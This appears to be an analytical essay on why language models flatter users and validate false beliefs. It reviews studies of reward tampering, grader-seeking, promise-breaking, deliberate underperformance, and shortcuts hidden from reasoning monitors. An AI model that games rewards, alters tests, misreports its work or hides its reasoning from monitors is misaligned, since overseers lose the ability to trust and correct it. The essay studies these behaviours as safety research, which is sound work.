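A finely tuned habit fits equally well, because raters' own preferences vary with openness. When Chatbot Arena users made contested claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 18.8 percentage points at low openness and 6.0 at medium openness. Training on such votes would reward agreement more strongly after a defensive message than after a mixed one. A model could then learn to agree in response to defensiveness itself, without any prediction of what the user will like. (Community Alignment shows the reverse for contested claims, with gaps of 6.2 points at low openness and 11.6 at medium,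 so different ratings could teach different habits.)

The shape of the decline doesn't show which reading is right. Agreement fell by 17.6 points from low to medium openness but by only 2.6 from medium to high, as if the models were responding more to signs of defensiveness than to degrees of openness. However, people who give mixed signals may tolerate correction nearly as well as people who ask for it, in which case a model optimized for approval would also treat the two groups alike.

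The 14% that remains at high openness may reflect a habit that persists when users don't want it, but some of these answers may come from models that didn't notice the error, and the automated grader tended to flag too many. A model that predicted approval accurately might also sometimes agree with open users, because raters in HH-RLHF still favored the more agreeable answer to these users' invalid claims by 6.7 points.

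The messages at each level also contain different claims, which complicates the comparison. The researchers balanced the levels for subject, stakes and the kind of pressure on the model, but the defensive users' claims may still have been harder to refute. A better comparison would keep the claim fixed and involve users whose tone conflicts with their known preferences, such as someone who sounds defensive but has always rated corrections highly.

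Something close to this conflict arises in everyday use. nostalgebraist's essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit", roughly the difference between a habit and a want. Its example is Claude Opus, which tends to make its work look more successful than it is. Users can easily get Opus to understand that they dislike this, but getting it to stop is nearly impossible. A model would change its behavior if it wanted to satisfy the user, or if it wanted a gullible judge to think the user was satisfied.

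This is one person's experience, mostly with programming, and others in the discussion below the essay had seen more cheating. One commenter also doubted that reflexes and pursuit are different in kind, arguing that more varied training would make reflexes more sophisticated and more sensitive to the situation, until they produced most of the behavior a goal would. The commenter may be right about the mechanism, but a reflex that a user can't switch off by discussing it with the model is still far from behaving like a goal.

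### Conversations without a user

When two models talk to each other, there is no person to please, yet some pairs still drift toward spiritual themes. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) divides this drift, known as the "spiritual bliss attractor", into six phases. In the first phase, the models discuss a task, and less than 5% of the content concerns their own thinking. In the second, they begin to reflect on the conversation, and this share rises to 25–40%. A language model classifies both whole dialogues and 14-message stretches to track the change.

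The drift fits a drive toward such themes, but it also fits a habit of agreeing, since two agreeable models can keep raising each other's enthusiasm. It doesn't rule out a desire for approval either, because each model usually receives the other's messages as if they were a user's and may respond as if a person had written them.

A more direct test would measure how often a model agrees with false claims. Researchers could put a false claim in another model's opening message and vary whether the model being tested believes it is talking to a person, talking to a program, or writing an answer nobody will read. If agreement is a habit, its rate would be similar in all three cases. If the model wants a person's approval, it would agree most often when it believes it is talking to a person.

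Score-seeking is the hardest to test this way. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a model that pursues reward would do when no reward seems to be available. It might behave as though it were still in training, in case it was. A score-seeking chatbot could then keep flattering users even when there was no sign that its responses were being graded.

### New ways to win approval

A chatbot that wants approval can seek it through methods that training never rewarded. Some evidence of this comes from Williams and colleagues, who trained chatbots with simulated users. The chatbots learned to nudge users toward risky choices and then also lied about bookings. Wanting approval explains the lie, since it pleased users, but so does a broad habit of telling people that things are going well.

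In an older experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested a more drastic extension, from flattering users to altering the reward itself. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks whose rewards it could game. The early tasks rewarded agreeing with users' political views and other flattery, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, without having trained it to change that code.

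The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of the 45, it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A version trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Training on milder forms of gaming can therefore lead a model to tamper with its reward, though rarely.

The result is weaker evidence about sycophancy alone, because the series included the checklist task, which already resembles tampering. A desire for the user's approval wouldn't explain the tampering, since editing the reward does nothing for the user. Score-seeking would explain it, but a model that consistently pursued its score should have tampered far more often than once in about 700 trials. A weak tendency to seek the score, or a habit of gaming that occasionally carried over to a new target, fits the rate better. Models have since become much better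 at recognizing when and how they are being graded, so the rate may not hold for current systems.

Another commenter on nostalgebraist's essay noted that chatbots seem not to manipulate the AI judges that developers often use to rate answers for tone and character. If models pursued high ratings flexibly, some should try this, for instance by writing text meant to override the judge's instructions. The commenter knew of no such reports from the major developers. Models may lack the skill, or ordinary flattery may already earn nearly the highest rating. Still, the absence of such attempts fits habit better than flexible pursuit of approval.

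### New tastes in the grader

Score-seeking, unlike the other reading, predicts that a model that learns its grader likes something new will start to supply it, even if no one has ever rewarded it for doing so. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model that behaves this way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and found that it also exploited the other five.

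Separate habits for each rewarded bias can't explain this, because training never rewarded the five test behaviors. The model seems to have learned a general rule of doing what reward models like and applied it to facts it had only read about. But the researchers deliberately trained it to follow such a rule. Their experiment shows that a language model can seek high scores and how it behaves when it does. It doesn't show that ordinary training on approval produces score-seeking.

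Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, looked for score-seeking in models that nobody had designed to have it. They also used invented documents, but made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. For example, one copy might learn that the grader rewards programs written in a certain style while users prefer the alternative, and the other would learn the reverse. Both then received the same programming tasks.

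Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for how often a copy shows feature $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ likes $f$ and the other party $D$ dislikes it. The measure of score-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive difference means the model's behavior follows the grader's supposed taste more than the other party's. Describing only the grader's taste wouldn't be enough, because a model might infer that users share it and adopt the style to please them. The researchers saw a similar inference in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

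The researchers put the beliefs into training documents instead of the prompt because capable models may recognize a prompt about graders as a test. When the researchers stated the conflict openly, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the user.

In one experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then turned out to need that tool to finish its programming task. The researchers tested versions saved early and late in a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

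| Saved version | Broke the promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when it believed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. When given no documents, the late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table, so most of the effect came from learning that the grader valued honesty. This suggests the model's dishonesty depended largely on what it thought would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar change.

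The late version also responded more to the grader's supposed preferences on neutral matters such as quotation marks. Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, the grader's influence increased during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed little. So training in this case strengthened score-seeking rather than a general readiness to please, but the increase was small or uncertain on some ordinary programming tasks.

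The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points on short tasks. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so a habit limited to those tricks doesn't explain the change well.

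Højmark and colleagues tested their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, trained to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right target. It had the most trouble with the version trained to please users, the most relevant one here, which sided slightly with the grader on three of the four kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues think that this version had learned its target least well and that the original model already leaned toward the grader. Training did move it toward users, but a researcher who applied the method to a commercial chatbot could still conclude that it seeks high scores when it actually has a weak desire for users' approval.

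These tests show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. However, most of them involved programming, where a grader's criteria are often easy to guess, and the evidence that this responsiveness grows over time comes from a single training run. Whether training on users' clicks has the same effect in conversation remains unknown.

Models' written reasoning provides similar but less certain evidence. In a 2026 post, OpenAI reports that during some of this capabilities training, models reasoned more about how a task was graded, rewarded or overseen. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. But a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down. In tests designed to provoke score-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts, while their final actions targeted it in 39 to 42%.

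*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a test closer to chat, in which a user claims to be one of the model's graders before making a request. Another model then reads the first model's private reasoning and records whether it gives the grader's wishes as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a test. Because the user and the grader are the same person, compliance alone couldn't show whether the model was seeking a high score or the user's approval. The stated reasons might show which, to the extent that they reflect what produced the answer.

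### Approval in later conversations

A chatbot that wanted to maximize its approval over time would sometimes give up some approval now to get more later. It might encourage users to return, turn them against people who doubt it, or leave notes that help its later conversations go well. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that, as of August 2025, chatbots weren't pursuing users' delusions in this strategic way.

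Their concession counts against a desire for approval that outlasts the conversation, but not against one that ends with it. A chatbot might work hard to please a hedge fund manager today and not care whether anyone praises it tomorrow. The concession also concerns a rather specific desire, since a model that liked approval in general would have no reason to seek out delusional users unless they gave more of it.

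A similar question arises for score-seeking. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, an essay on LessWrong, contrasts models that care only about reward in the current episode with models that also care about reward in other episodes. An episode is a stretch of activity that shares one reward, which for a chatbot could be a single rated answer. For near-future models that pursue reward for its own sake, the essay estimates a 55% chance that they care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they care about later ones and behave strategically in training to protect this goal, and a 20% chance that they care about later ones but don't protect the goal.

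The argument for the narrower goal is that helping other episodes can reduce reward in the current one, so training tends to remove the tendency to help them. This pressure is weak if episodes never affect each other, as in much current training. Text on the internet also refers to all copies of a chatbot by one name, which might lead a model to count its copies' rewards as its own. In the essay's main example of helping other episodes, a model built to cheat was asked to write instructions for a system that detects cheating. It quietly weakened them, although the system would not be used on its current answer.

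So far, there is little evidence that chatbots act to gain later approval. After training on hearts, Meta's assistants said goodbye more often and asked fewer follow-up questions, which gave them fewer chances to receive more hearts. The manifestos and "seed" prompts that spread among users in 2025 look more strategic, since they could recreate a chatbot's character in new conversations. But users chose which texts to keep and share, so texts that people wanted to pass on would have spread even if no model had aimed for this.

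Selection between versions could favor a different goal. Redwood Research describes a model whose goal is to be the one in use, whatever its reward. If a company releases the version that brings users back most often, such a model would have a reason to make itself hard to give up. Choosing among a handful of versions is probably too weak a pressure to create this goal, but it could preserve the goal if it arose some other way.

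Even clear evidence that a model seeks high scores wouldn't show why it seeks them. It might value a high score in itself, or pursue one so that developers won't change some other goal it has. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the study by Højmark and colleagues, the researchers say their results fit both explanations. They propose changing what a model believes will happen if it pleases or displeases its graders. A model that cares about the score only as a means should lose interest in it once it believes that graders have no power over its other goals.

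### An experiment to separate the four

The same method of changing a model's beliefs could be used on a chatbot trained for approval. Researchers would invent an online community whose members send messages containing false beliefs, then teach copies of the chatbot different facts about it through synthetic documents. Three facts would vary independently, which requires eight copies:

- whether members privately rate validation or correction more highly ($u = 1$ for validation, 0 for correction);
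- whether the chatbot's grader rewards validation or correction in conversations with them ($g = 1$ or 0);
- whether members reply cheerfully after validation or after correction ($t = 1$ or 0).

The documents would explain that the tone of members' replies follows a local custom, so a cheerful reply would not necessarily mean approval. They would describe what people and graders prefer, but not how chatbots respond, because a model could imitate any response they described.

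Every copy would then receive exactly the same messages. Many would sound defensive, a cue that usually goes with a desire for agreement. Since no cue in the messages would differ between copies, a habit tied to tone would produce the same answers in all eight. Let $V(u,g,t)$ be the share of answers that endorse the false belief. The effect of members' approval is

$$\Delta_u = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g,t}\big[V(1,g,t) - V(0,g,t)\big]$$

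and $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_t$ are the corresponding effects of the grader's taste and of cheerful replies.

| What the model learned | Effect of members' approval, $\Delta_u$ | Effect of the grader's taste, $\Delta_g$ | Effect of cheerful replies, $\Delta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of agreeing | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Want for the user's approval | Large | Near zero | Near zero |
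| Score-seeking | Near zero | Large | Near zero |
| Drive for cheerful replies | Near zero | Near zero | Large |

Suppose the chatbot endorses the belief in 60% of answers when members like validation and in 15% when they like correction, whatever the other two facts are. Then $\Delta_u$ is 45 points, the other effects are zero, and the chatbot behaves as if it wanted approval. Two large effects would point to a mixture. All three effects would be near zero if the chatbot either agreed out of habit or reliably corrected false beliefs, but its overall rate of validation would be high in the first case and low in the second.

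Repeating the experiment on the same model from before approval training would test whether that training was responsible. If $\Delta_u$ was already 40 points then, the model had mostly learned to follow users' tastes in some other way, perhaps from imitating people.

With 1,000 answers per copy and a validation rate of about 30%, random variation in the answers would give each effect a standard error of about one percentage point. Differences between training runs would add to this error, so each copy should be trained several times.

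A larger danger is that the chatbot might not use what it had read. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state the invented facts when asked but failed to recall them during a task. In this experiment, such a failure would look just like a habit. Training can also change beliefs in unintended ways. When the researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that it would lose knowledge if it scored too well on a test, it sometimes concluded that this had already happened and deliberately did badly. The experiment would therefore need comparison models trained to have each of the four dispositions, to check that the method could recognize them.

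The experiment can detect another drive only if researchers guess what it is. If all three effects were near zero in the chatbot but appeared as expected in the comparison models, a habit would be the leading explanation, though a drive that researchers hadn't guessed would remain possible. They could then test other candidates in place of cheerful replies, such as whether validation leads the conversation toward spirals and awakening.

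## What happened when developers trained against it

Developers began trying to remove sycophancy as soon as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 became notorious, and their results bear on two forecasts. The first comes from the strongest form of the approval explanation, which holds that a faulty training signal is the only cause of false validation. If so, correcting the signal should remove the behavior permanently. A model that kept validating false beliefs after its developer had fully corrected the reward would count against this forecast, as would a return of the behavior while the reward stayed the same. A partial improvement would not, since the correction may have been partial too.

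Yudkowsky and Soares made the other forecast in August 2025, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They expected companies to make AI-induced psychosis rarer, because it damages their reputations and because current methods are good at suppressing visible symptoms. After that, they expected new symptoms to keep appearing as companies suppressed old ones, at least until models become smart enough to fake the behavior their engineers are looking for. They doubted that any training the companies can do would fix the underlying cause.

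It is hard to say what could prove the approval-training explanation wrong. Its proponents add in footnotes that they wouldn't be surprised to see the problem mostly solved, because a patch can hide one kind of odd behavior without changing its cause. Their explanation therefore allows for the behavior to persist because companies failed to stop it, or to disappear because companies hid it, so even a model with no visible faults might still have the underlying problem.

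Researchers can test the forecast if someone says in advance where to look. If the source remains, false validation should persist in kinds of conversation that the new training left out, or some related fault should grow as flattery declines. If researchers found that false validation had fallen about as much in those conversations as on the developer's own tests, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to explain why their prediction failed.

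### How a penalty can move the behavior

A faulty signal can also produce whack-a-mole if the developer's correction misses some forms of sycophancy. Suppose a base policy corrects a false belief in 80% of its answers, endorses it with open flattery in 10%, and endorses it subtly in the other 10%. As in the earlier example, raters prefer either kind of endorsement to a correction 60% of the time, and $\beta = 5$. The developer then subtracts 1 from the reward of every answer that a judge recognizes as sycophantic, but the judge recognizes only open flattery.

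| Answer | Base policy | Trained on approval | Trained on approval with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly flattering endorsement | 10% | 32.7% | 0.3% |
| Subtle endorsement | 10% | 32.7% | 48.5% |
| Correction | 80% | 34.5% | 51.1% |

The penalty has cut the sycophancy that the judge detects by 99%, but the model still endorses the false belief in almost half of its answers, down from about 65%, and subtle sycophancy has become more common. The calculation doesn't involve any drive, so evidence that sycophancy has moved elsewhere would fit Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast without favoring their explanation of the cause.

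### From a new system prompt to GPT-5

OpenAI's quickest remedy was to change ChatGPT's standing instructions while it prepared to restore an earlier model. The programmer Simon Willison published the two versions, which Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce. On April 25, the instructions told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preference and to "try to match the user's vibe". By April 28, they told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The earlier instructions asked for some of the mirroring that people complained about, so they may have caused some of it.

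The new wording didn't end the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a July 2025 essay whose author could still easily get chatbots to feed delusions, and an August 19 complaint about ChatGPT's flattery. They also point out that most of their cases date from well after April 28. Cases dated by a news article are weaker evidence, because reporters often describe conversations from months earlier.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI also promised deeper changes, including revising its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. People would then judge the chatbot over a longer period, but OpenAI would still be measuring their satisfaction.

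OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to elicit them. The system card gives scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers.

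If the same kind of scorer supplied both the reward and the test result, GPT-5 may have learned partly how to score well on it. OpenAI's early tests on live traffic are more reassuring. In a random sample of responses, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less common in those to free users and 75% less common in those to paying users.

These large reductions show that a developer can change the behavior a good deal by changing the reward, but they are weaker evidence about what caused it. A penalty for agreeing would also suppress agreement that a model had learned by imitating people. OpenAI also added its penalty without removing approval from the system. The component of GPT-5 that chooses which model answers a question still learns from signals that include how often people prefer each response.

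OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction, as the approval explanation would predict. Many users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, then made GPT-5 friendlier, with more phrases like "good question". According to The Decoder, the company said internal tests showed no increase in flattery. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth can raise the rate of false validation without any change in praise, so a test for flattery might have missed an increase in false validation.

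In October, Altman announced a version of ChatGPT that would let people choose a personality closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o. If ChatGPT went back to validating false beliefs with such a personality, the simplest explanation would be that OpenAI had again given people what they liked. Only a return without such a change in personality would suggest a deeper cause.

### Simulated patients

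Later in August 2025, the researcher Tim Hua compared how eleven models respond to someone losing touch with reality. He had another model, Grok-4, play nine invented people whose psychosis worsened over 12 messages, then grade the replies. Mowshowitz discusses the results in *AI Craziness Notes*.

Hua found that DeepSeek-V3 did worst by far. When one character proposed jumping off a peak to see whether he could fly, it told him to jump. Gemini 2.5 Pro was quite sycophantic, and GPT-4o was slightly more likely to go along with the user. GPT-5 was a notable improvement because it could sound supportive while disagreeing. Claude 4 Sonnet also did well.

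But on Spiral-Bench, a similar test with 20-turn conversations, Claude 4 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o. Hua suspected that the characters made the difference. Hua's characters were visibly distressed, often after a divorce or a lost job, while Spiral-Bench's resembled excitable amateur theorists. When Hua pasted messages from both tests into Claude's website, only those from Spiral-Bench drew wild replies. Changing the model that played the user made no apparent difference.

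Mowshowitz favors a slightly different reading, in which Claude reinforced certain themes that it easily fell into, while GPT-4o reinforced anything. On either reading, a developer could teach a chatbot to recognize a person in crisis without making it less willing to praise a user's faster-than-light engine. Someone like Allan Brooks, who started with a question about mathematics, would probably have looked more like a Spiral-Bench character than one of Hua's.

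Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rejected false beliefs most bluntly. Readers of Hua's results noted that Moonshot had relied less on human ratings and more on tasks with checkable answers. That fits the approval explanation, but Kimi K2 differs from the other models in so many ways that the comparison is hardly controlled.

Yudkowsky objected to the grading. Hua had scored the models partly against advice for therapists, which recommends gentle questions over direct contradiction. Yudkowsky didn't want the model that will help scientists to learn how to maneuver people out of bad ideas without offending them. He would rather it blurted out that they were wrong. Mowshowitz agrees that this would be nice but doubts that the average user would like it. Rewarding tactful correction does make a model endorse fewer delusions, but it also gives the model more practice at managing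 people's reactions.

### The audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5

The most careful independent comparison is *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which a Princeton-led team published in April 2026. Most researchers test models through an API, which lets a program send messages to a model directly. The Princeton team also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied every message across by hand.

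The team used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania or psychosis, and speculative ideas. Each opening began one 20-turn conversation with each model through each interface, for a total of 56 conversations. Kimi K2 played the user and was told to be trusting and willing to be led into delusion, but not to steer the conversation there itself. Two research assistants marked every instance of eight behaviors in the replies and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The scores below are the total strength per turn, averaged over conversations and the two graders.

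| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalates the story or emotion | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Flatters the user | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Gives harmful advice | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Pushes back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Refers the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

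On the website, reinforcement of delusions fell by about 70% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and flattery fell by about half. These results come from people outside OpenAI and are the best evidence that GPT-5 improved on false validation as well as flattery. Pushback rose only from 0.31 to 0.44, well within the margin of error, so GPT-5 was not clearly more likely to contradict delusions.

The researchers conclude from GPT-5's score of 0.78 that it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. That may be too harsh, because a single strong instance adds 3 to the total, so the score could reflect flattery in well under half of the turns. The two graders also agreed only weakly about what counted as flattery (a correlation of 0.21), though switching between them didn't change any of the main results.

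On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions about equally for the first few turns and diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation, so a test of three or four messages would have missed most of GPT-5's improvement. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, whereas GPT-5 suggested it more and more as the conversation went on.

GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o when the conversation began with open-ended intellectual exploration than when it began with mania or a conspiracy. Only a few of the 14 openings were exploratory, but Claude was weak in the same kind of conversation on Spiral-Bench. An incomplete correction would leave a gap like this.

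The team compared its API tests from early October 2025 with Spiral-Bench's from mid-August, using the same 14 openings and an AI grader. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. So the GPT-5 that OpenAI released with a greatly improved sycophancy score still did badly in these conversations, even if it did better than GPT-4o.

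OpenAI was working on this problem during those weeks, which may explain the reversal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October, introduces tests of how models respond to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and reports that an update had cut substandard responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. The new tests use difficult cases that earlier models had handled poorly, so error rates on them don't describe ordinary use. Platformer reports that the improvement over GPT-4o was smaller, at 39 to 52%, when clinicians judged the responses. The clinicians disagreed about whether a response was desirable up to 29% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can train for it.

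This sequence suggests that the penalty for ordinary sycophancy didn't fully carry over to delusional conversations and that OpenAI had to target them separately. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly call that whack-a-mole, but the same thing would happen if the first penalty hadn't covered those conversations.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The models in these comparisons are old, and newer ones appear to do better. *Protecting well-being of users*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic post, reports that the Claude 4.5 models of late 2025 scored 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 in automated tests of sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions.

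Another test in *Protecting well-being of users* is closer to the situation where Brooks's chatbot went wrong. Anthropic took real conversations with older models and had newer models continue them from the middle, with the older models' replies left in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately in 73% of cases, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. The test covers the handling of vulnerable users more generally, so it doesn't isolate false validation. But a model that does well only in fresh conversations should do badly on it. Sonnet 4.5 still failed about a quarter of the time, which suggests how much the earlier part of a conversation can influence a model's responses.

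In its mid-2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone. This is one of the few documented cases of a related fault increasing as sycophancy decreased. It looks more like ordinary overcorrection than a strange drive showing up in a different form, since a model trained to agree less will sometimes disagree too much. Overcorrection is also harmful, because some users' unlikely ideas are good.

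In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the results of a broad set of safety tests, including tests of users' well-being, as mixed compared with Mythos 5. The two models did about equally well in conversations of several turns. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests on Anthropic's website, so changing the system prompt helps even a model with far more safety training than GPT-4o had.

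OpenAI cautions in a September 2026 revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in alignment tests of this newer model doesn't establish that it is reliable across settings, partly because the model may recognize that it is being tested.

The improvement was measured in conversations much shorter than the kind that made false validation famous, so applying it to those cases is an extrapolation. Among the tests whose length is known, the longest runs to 20 turns, and OpenAI's original sycophancy test used a fixed set of messages. Brooks's conversation lasted about three weeks. The Princeton team also turned off ChatGPT's memory between conversations, although it suspects that memory makes delusions worse.

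### Whether the disposition or only its display changed

A developer could lower a model's sycophancy score by making it less inclined to validate false beliefs, but the score would also fall if the model validated them in ways that graders overlook, or behaved well mainly when it suspected a test. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of GPT-5's release, raises the worry that training against visible sycophancy may only make it subtler.

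The model recognizing that it was being tested can't easily explain OpenAI's results on live traffic, because those conversations came from ordinary users. The scorer could still have missed subtler flattery. The audit reduces that concern somewhat, since its human graders checked for reinforcement of delusions separately from praise and found that both had declined.

Test recognition has become a larger problem since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's measurement of it in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioral tests, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Scores were high enough to indicate this in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.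 cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed. Awareness might have made Mythos 5.2 kinder, blunter or more careful, so a good sycophancy score from such tests should be trusted less, though it is unclear how much less.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

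The parallel with sycophancy is imperfect, because OpenAI reports scoring GPT-5's responses, and a response that no longer endorses a delusion is an improvement whatever the reasoning behind it. In an experiment closer to the subject, Hadida and colleagues (2026) penalized signs of sycophancy in the written reasoning of two small models. The models learned to write reasoning that the judge accepted, but they kept giving sycophantic answers.

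A student at Stanford University tested a penalty on the whole response and also measured sycophancy inside the model. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on two-option science questions in which the user always claimed to be fairly sure of the wrong answer. One version was rewarded only for the right answer. Another also lost reward based on how much it deferred to the user, which a judge scored from 0 to 100. For the internal measure, the student took the difference between the original model's activity when told to flatter and when told to be honest, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues did with different kinds of answers. Adding this difference to the model's activity raised its judged sycophancy from 4 to 90, so the measure was related to the behavior.

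In two training runs with the penalty, the judge's score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points on 200 new questions. The internal measure rose slightly, by about a tenth of its normal variation between responses. Training that only rewarded correct answers left the internal measure almost unchanged.

The student had the original, untrained model read the new responses, and the internal measure came out just as high, so the change was in the text and not in how the trained model processed it. This makes it unlikely that the model hid its sycophancy while becoming more sycophantic inside. The judge and the internal measure disagreed about the same responses, and the judge isn't necessarily wrong. The internal measure might have been picking up a polite or accommodating tone, and the model chose the right answer slightly more often after training. The project tested one small model on one kind of question,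 so it is a reason to check such penalties on larger models but provides little evidence about GPT-5.

Its last experiment may be the most useful in practice. The student added the internal measure to the reward as a second penalty. The internal measure dropped far below its starting point, while the judge's score hardly moved. Once a measure becomes part of the reward, a good result on it is weaker evidence that the behavior has changed. A developer who wants to know whether a fix has worked therefore needs at least one measure that training never uses.
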